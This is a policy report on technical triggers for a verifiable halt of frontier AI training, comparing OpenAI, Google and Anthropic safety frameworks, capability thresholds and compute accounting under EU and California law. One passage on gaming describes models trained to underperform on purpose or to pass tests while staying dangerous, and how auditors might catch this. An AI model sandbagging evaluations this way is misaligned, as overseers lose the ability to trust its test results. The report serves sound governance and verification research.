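# Technical triggers for a verifiable conditional halt of frontier AI training

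## What a conditional halt is and what makes its trigger verifiable

A conditional halt is a commitment or rule to stop specified AI training if a stated condition is met, and to resume it only when a second condition, also set in advance, is met. Unlike a moratorium, which starts on a set date, a conditional halt starts only when a measurement reaches a threshold. The trigger consists of the quantity measured, the threshold and the measuring procedure. A complete commitment also specifies who measures and how often, which activities must stop, how quickly they must stop, and the condition for resuming them.

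The halt would apply to the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build these models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, agreed that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such agreement does little if nobody can tell whether a rival is keeping to it, which is why there is interest in triggers that a verifier, a party other than the developer, can check.

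### How a frontier model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Throughout the run, a developer can track training compute and loss. Compute is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error of the model's predictions on text held back from training. Either measure could serve as a trigger during the run, and a developer can also estimate a planned run's FLOP before it starts.

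Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Its most important method for this report is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for high-scoring outputs or actions, such as working code. Developers alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specification. On each saved version, they can run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous or advanced task. Models also take actions in software environments at this stage, so a trigger could use the incident rate, which is the number of harmful or unauthorised actions of a defined severity per run, hour or task.

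The developer then connects the model to tools and other software and puts it to use, sometimes only inside the company. A trigger tied to public release would miss anything that happens during this internal use. A trigger that covered only pretraining would miss even more because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

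### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

The idea entered company policy in September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, with stricter security and release rules at each level. Anthropic (2023) said the system implicitly required it to pause training of more powerful models if its models outgrew its ability to comply with the safety rules. A week later ARC Evals, now METR, a testing group that had advised Anthropic, published a general version of the approach. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states which capabilities it could not handle safely, which protections it needs, how it will test, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can tell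 that it kept its word. METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and valued them partly as practice for regulation.

A company that stops alone may simply hand the lead to another. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from the end of the same month, therefore proposed that one failed test should stop several developers. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
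2. A developer whose model fails pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains and studies the model and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold.

They worked out four versions, which differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides that they may resume |
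|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor working for all of them | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett preferred all the other versions to voluntary pausing. They thought the mutual auditor version came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, and eventually wanted a legal requirement. The obstacle they stressed most was antitrust law, because an agreement among competitors to stop work can look like a restraint of trade.

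Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave these promises their usual name, "if-then" commitments, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They asked companies to lay out such commitments while regulation was still incomplete, and asked governments for rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it delays deployment or development if it needs more time to do so.

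In this form, the halt is a fallback, which makes it harder to verify. Someone has to establish both that the model has the capability and that the protections are inadequate, and the second judgement is often more subjective. A plain halt stops training at the capability threshold regardless of protections, so verifying its trigger requires only measuring the capability.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text ends by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not specify who would make that assessment, and companies need only explain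 how, "if at all", outsiders take part. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on shared risk thresholds.

### What stops, and what lets it start again

"Stop training" is ambiguous. Alaga and Schuett would have a developer pause four things: training of the model that failed evaluation and of similar models, including fine-tuning and planned runs; deployment; access to similar models already released; and publication of related research. They did not specify which models count as similar. They also warned that a company that keeps improving its algorithms on small models during a pause could make a sudden leap once large runs are allowed again.

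*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offers a cruder definition that is easier to check. Its simplest option is to make companies spend all their compute on serving existing models to customers. Any other use of the chips is a breach, so an auditor doesn't need to judge which research is dangerous. The group concedes that companies might still generate data for later training runs, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

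Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. If the thresholds were the same, a developer could resume after adjusting the model until it scored just under the threshold. Resuming can also depend on the state of safety research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for log-perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use as a basis for shared safety standards. In a passage reproduced in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki proposed limits that developers would not cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The passage combines a measured quantity with a condition for going further, but does not specify who would take the measurement, how often, or how quickly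 a run would have to end.

Some commitments also let a developer out of a halt because of what its rivals are doing. METR allowed for a developer to continue if it judged the risk from other companies' scaling unacceptable and had exhausted its alternatives, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's version in the Carnegie Endowment primer releases a developer from its commitment when a rival outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. These escape clauses are triggers too, and they are hard to verify because they depend on facts about a rival's unreleased work.

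### Five tests for a trigger

Whether outsiders can trust a halt depends on whether its trigger was defined in advance, fires before the harm, has known error rates, is hard for the developer to game, and can be checked by an outsider without taking the developer's word.

Defining a trigger in advance prevents a dispute over its meaning when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The online essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates the problem with conditions that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI exhibiting "what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It finds that models have met or nearly met these conditions and concludes that companies should pause. No company had promised to do so, and a phrase like "looks like" would have let any company deny that the condition had been met. Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer is much more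 precise. His threshold for weapons advice specifies the person receiving it (a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no relevant expertise) and a chance of success, for instance above 10 percent.

However, making a trigger more precise can weaken its connection to the danger it is meant to detect. A participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same trade-off across types of threshold. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Estimates of the probability and size of a harm are closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet produce them reliably. Capability thresholds fall between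 the two, and most developers have chosen them.

Whether a trigger fires before the harm depends partly on how far its threshold is below D, the level of the measured quantity at which harm becomes possible. If the quantity grows by r a day, readings are T days apart and can be too low by as much as e, and a stop takes d days to carry out, the threshold can be no higher than D − r(T + d) − e. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, with weekly readings and a day to stop, can overshoot its threshold by 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

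Dangerous capabilities do not grow at a known daily rate, so nobody can fill in the formula for them. Karnofsky instead proposes a "buffer", where the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. How early it must take effect depends on the harm. METR wanted developers to have strong protection against theft before they built a model that could help to make bioweapons, so a test at release would be far too late.

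Both misses and false alarms matter. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that failed may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. Serious elicitation, which uses prompts, tools and tuning to bring out a model's full ability, makes misses less likely but does not eliminate them. Evaluators also commonly set tasks easier than the one they fear. This reduces misses, because a model that fails the easier task probably cannot do the harder one, but it produces more false alarms, since passing the easier task is only weak evidence that a model can do the harder one.

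The chance of a false alarm grows with each test, and a trigger that often caused needless halts would soon lose support. If a test has a 5 percent chance of firing wrongly and a developer runs it on 20 successive versions of a harmless model, the chance of at least one needless halt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

Companies may try to game the tests, since failing one could set them back by months. Alaga and Schuett expect that some developers may train models to pass the tests without making them less dangerous, and they recommend private test questions and long evaluations that involve people. A company could also train its models to underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.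 Alaga and Schuett also note that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that one that is behind might do so to catch up.

An outsider's check can fail even when every number is accurate, if the numbers come from a different model. Alaga and Schuett observe that the version of GPT-4 that auditors examined was not the one OpenAI deployed. One remedy they list is a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. The company supplying the compute could compare this hash with that of the tested version. Checks between countries have to work with even less trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) first turns governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, then distinguishes three kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

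### Detecting, confirming and compelling

Verifying a halt involves more than one task. One is to verify that the trigger fired, which means establishing a fact about a model or training run, such as its score, its loss, or the compute it has used. A single reliable measurement can be enough. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own files, so the verifier needs access to those files or to the model itself.

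Verifying that training has stopped means showing that no machines are still running it. A verifier who has confirmed that one data centre is idle still has to rule out that the developer moved the run elsewhere or continued it on chips that supposedly serve customers. The finding is also out of date within hours, so the checks have to continue for as long as the halt does. However, verifiers don't have to assess the model, because they can confirm that chips are idle without knowing any test results.

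Neither kind of evidence gives anyone the power to force a developer to stop. A contract may not be enough either. Alaga and Schuett note that in many jurisdictions it is hard to compel a party to carry out a contract, and a developer could keep training and pay the penalty. They suggest penalties tied to revenue, and terms of service under which cloud companies cut off compute during a pause. Even a regulator with full authority to shut down a training run can't respond to a crossed threshold if the developer tells no one about it.

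## Which thresholds in developers' safety frameworks can be checked

For now, developers set their own thresholds. They publish them in safety frameworks, which state what capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. The company also runs the tests and interprets the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ sharply in what happens once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's contains an order to halt development. Google's makes further development depend on how well the company protects the model from theft. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause.

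### OpenAI's halt at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

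| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
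| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model and suitable security while it develops one. High self-improvement requires only the security. At the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

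This is close to a conditional halt, but its condition for resuming is weak. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume once it has specified a standard, which it can do by writing a document. The framework's main text is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The framework lists security controls and example safeguards only for High, so outsiders have no Critical standard to check against. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

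OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A further clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements if a rival develops or releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Because the length of a Critical halt depends on which safeguards OpenAI requires, relaxing them could also shorten the halt. Outsiders would at least know from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had used the clause.

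In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts capabilities into three tiers, and the top tier for cyber offence has almost the same wording as Critical in the first document. The consequence is milder, however. Critical leads to a halt, whereas OpenAI's response under the new framework depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. If it is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use.

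### Google's condition on security

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" unless the company takes protective measures. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research by AI. In April 2026 Google added lower levels in some of these areas for significant rather than severe risks.

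Google also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Karnofsky recommended this kind of buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

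Reaching a critical level does not by itself stop training. Google requires adequate deployment safeguards before external release and, for models that could automate AI research, before high-risk internal use. It explicitly does not require these safeguards for further development, which depends only on the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Even this condition is flexible. Google can accept less security than it recommends if, for example, its protection matches what others apply to similar models. For misuse risks, it can also judge that a release adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards. Google makes these judgements itself and involves outside experts "as needed".

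### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause when version 3.0 of its safety policy, a complete rewrite, replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2023 policy implied a pause if the company's models outgrew its safety measures, and the 2024 version kept a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

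Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage
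- automated research that could "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams

For each threshold, Anthropic's own plan consists of safeguards, research and public reports. Its recommendations for the industry include stronger requirements, which Anthropic says it cannot follow "unilaterally and unconditionally".

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both limited to models past the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close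 race against careless rivals, where the pressure to keep going would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME much the same reason, and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

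This argument supports an exception for dangerous rivals more clearly than it supports removing the general promise. METR's original proposal already had such an exception. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer needs a reason to continue, and it must delay only if it finds strong evidence about its competitors, much of it concerning unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

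The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision. External review is required if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request an external review at any time.

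### How a description becomes a decision

Most thresholds describe a capability in words because developers can't directly test what they are worried about. They can't, for example, let a model help an amateur build a real biological weapon. Instead, they test easier or safer tasks that resemble the dangerous ability and judge how much the results prove.

OpenAI explains in most detail how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Automated tests run first, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. The framework doesn't include these scores. Testers use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a refusal would hide what it can do. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find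 that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation by human experts. The finding also reflects "holistic judgment", so a model can score above the indicative threshold without being found to have the capability.

Anthropic's early policy was more specific. It required tests every three months, 1 percent of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous one. These rules were precise enough for the company to identify its own violations. In its first-year review, described in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged finishing one round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to establish the buffer. The 2024 revision extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed figures for elicitation and the buffer with general requirements.

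Anthropic gave sound reasons for this change. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or give false alarms, that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that the science could not support a precise buffer. But the change removed some of the few numbers an auditor could have checked. Most of the remaining deadlines are for paperwork, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months, and missing one does not stop any training.

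A threshold defined in words also gets harder to apply as models approach it. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The current version of that threshold includes numbers. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly due to automated research. To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An outsider would struggle to establish the inputs to this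 calculation, which include how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the acceleration came from automation.

In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. Under the doubling test, models could therefore be doing a large share of AI research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

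### From text to verdict on Astra

OpenAI, for example, applied such wording to its model Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra. The *Preparedness Framework* rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find "zero-day" flaws (those still unknown to a system's makers), from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and to build working attacks on them with no human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

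In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. It began to require its strictest security for work on Astra before it had shown that the model had that capability. Treating "cannot rule out" as a trigger makes misses less likely but causes more false alarms. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done this with earlier thresholds too.

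On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that "all together" this evidence put Astra over the threshold.

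The evidence is strong, but deciding whether it meets the definition still takes judgement. OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many", which ones count as critical, or what test score would have been enough. It also did not say which of the two conditions Astra met, though its summary for general readers follows the first. A company that wanted the opposite verdict could have argued from the same results that one browser and one operating system are not "many". An outside tester with access to Astra could repeat the tests, but would have to make their own judgement about whether the results meet the definition.

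OpenAI said the verdict required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and judged in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had paused some training in the preceding weeks but restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before the announcement. It released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the condition for ending a Critical halt, because the framework contained no Critical standard.

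### How the triggers score

The *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's policy contain ten thresholds in total. Only two, both for automated AI research, set a numerical cut-off for the capability. Three, all OpenAI's Critical levels, require development itself to stop. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can require a delay, depending on Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is the only one of the ten that both sets a numerical cut-off and requires a halt. The nine tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contain no numerical cut-off.

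The table applies the five tests to the main triggers, on the basis of the published wording.

| Trigger | Defined in advance | Fires before harm | Known error rates | Hard to game | Outsider can check | Stops training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |
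| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement, measured by speed | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes, until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI: top governance tier for cyber offence | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No, but can block deployment |
| Google: alert threshold | Partly | Yes, if the buffer is large enough | No | Partly | Partly | Only if security is inadequate |

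No trigger has known error rates. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but its framework gives no figure for either. OpenAI and Google score better than Anthropic on resistance to gaming because their frameworks commit them to serious efforts to draw out a model's capabilities, although the developer still chooses the tests. For triggers listed in the table as partly checkable by an outsider, a tester with access to the model could repeat the measurements but not confirm the verdict. For automated AI research, even the measurements depend on the company's internal records.

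OpenAI's speed measure for self-improvement is among the most precise triggers, but it would fire too late. In the framework's example, models must improve as much as they did from o1 to o3 every four weeks, for several months. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have gone through about three generations of models. The framework also includes an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but like some other thresholds, it has no number attached.

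None of the triggers is fully defined in advance, partly because companies can rewrite them. Anthropic changed or clarified its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and changed the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the revision would bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

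In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a rule that doesn't depend on a capability threshold. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. A run would stop unless the developer had made the case for continuing. A verifier could easily check that the document exists and is dated before the run, but judging whether its argument is good enough would be as subjective as deciding whether a model is Critical.

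## Training compute as a trigger

A compute threshold takes much less judgement to apply. The developer adds up the operations used to train a model, and the trigger fires when the total passes a number set in advance. A developer can estimate that total before the run starts, which it can't do with a test score. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such thresholds "currently one of the best options available" for identifying models that need closer scrutiny. Their main weakness is that developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so a threshold that fits today's models will soon be too high.

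### Two ways to count

One way to estimate training compute is with the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used per token.

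The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they actually achieve) and the running time. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 40 percent utilisation, 20,000 of these chips perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 6.8 × 10²³ a day, and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 146 days.

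A verifier using the first method needs the developer's records of the model and its data. The second method relies on facts that outsiders can partly establish, such as the number of chips at a site, but they also have to estimate utilisation and know the number format. The format matters because the H100 can work about twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows how many days the same 20,000 chips would take to reach 10²⁶ operations.

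| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 195 days | 97 days |
| 40 percent | 146 days | 73 days |
| 50 percent | 117 days | 58 days |

A verifier who assumes 40 percent utilisation when the true figure is 50 percent would predict the trigger date 29 days too late. At 40 percent utilisation, mistaking an 8-bit run for a 16-bit one would make the prediction 73 days too late. Utilisation is hard to estimate from outside because it depends on more than the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that slow memory can keep a cluster well below its theoretical speed, and that large runs also depend on how fast chips can exchange data. It proposes using these factors for secondary checks, because they are too complex and variable to serve as a trigger.

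A low enough threshold can allow for such errors. Suppose harm becomes possible at 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier takes weekly readings and assumes 40 percent utilisation when it may be 50 percent, and stopping takes a day. The run could add 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the eight days between one reading and a halt triggered by the next, and the reading could be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP too low. The threshold could then be no higher than about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

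Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The model generates many trial answers and may learn from only some of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is closer to 2 × N × G + 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, G the number of tokens generated and D the number trained on. If the developer discards most of the answers, a count based on D alone misses most of the compute. Text generation also tends to leave chips idle while they wait for data from memory, so a hardware-based estimate that assumes pretraining utilisation will be too high.

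### What the law counts

The European Union and California already have laws that set compute thresholds. The limits in the draft superintelligence treaty would stop a training run that crosses them. Neither law does this, but lawmakers in both places had to decide what counts toward the threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers can estimate compute with either of the two methods above, hardware-based or architecture-based. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable basis for now. The guidelines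 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that crosses it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Because integer operations count, developers cannot avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. However, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though it is less precise.

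| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, because it updates parameters | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Failed or repeated runs | Unclear; probably only if they contribute to the final model | Not mentioned |

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, under the EU's rule, developers must count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (model-produced training material). Under that wording, an abandoned run would seem not to count, though it may have taught the developer how to make the next one succeed.

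SB 53 leaves more room for dispute. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 4 × 10²⁵ on generating the training data crosses the threshold only if the data generation counts. The law also counts compute spent on "other material modifications" to an earlier model, without defining "material". It covers a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. This lets the law apply early in a run, but an outsider can't easily check what a developer intends.

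Read literally, SB 53 also has a gap for models trained by more than one company. A model's total compute includes the original run and later modifications, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute itself to cross the threshold. Two companies could therefore each do 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training on the same model, bringing its total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, without either becoming a frontier developer.

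### What the total leaves out

Even an exact count of the compute used to train a model would be a poor guide to its capability. In an illustrative example in Anthropic's safety policy, algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold in a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Soon after that, a developer could reach it while staying below even the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

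The rate of efficiency gains may also be rising. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Faster research should produce efficiency gains faster too, so a compute threshold would go out of date sooner than past trends suggest. Pretraining loss is attractive as a trigger partly because it captures the gains made in pretraining.

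Compute thresholds also date from a time when pretraining drove most progress. Caputo (2025) observes that when progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could see who was buying the scarce resources and roughly predict what a run would produce. Later gains have depended more on reinforcement learning and on compute used when models answer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A full count of training compute would include some of the reinforcement learning behind these models, but not the extra compute used for each answer.

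Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can leave an even larger gap. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to write 2 trillion tokens and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about a twentieth of the compute used to train the original model and far below either legal threshold, yet the smaller model may have much of the original's ability. A rule could add the original model's training compute to the smaller model's total, but the verifier would then need to know where all the training data came from, including any text generated by a rival's model.

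A developer could also split up a run. If two sites with 10,000 chips each train one model together, each site will have performed only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the model's total reaches 10²⁶. The count therefore has to add up the model's training compute across all sites and stages of training. It is less clear what to do when a developer trains several models separately, each below the threshold, and then combines them.

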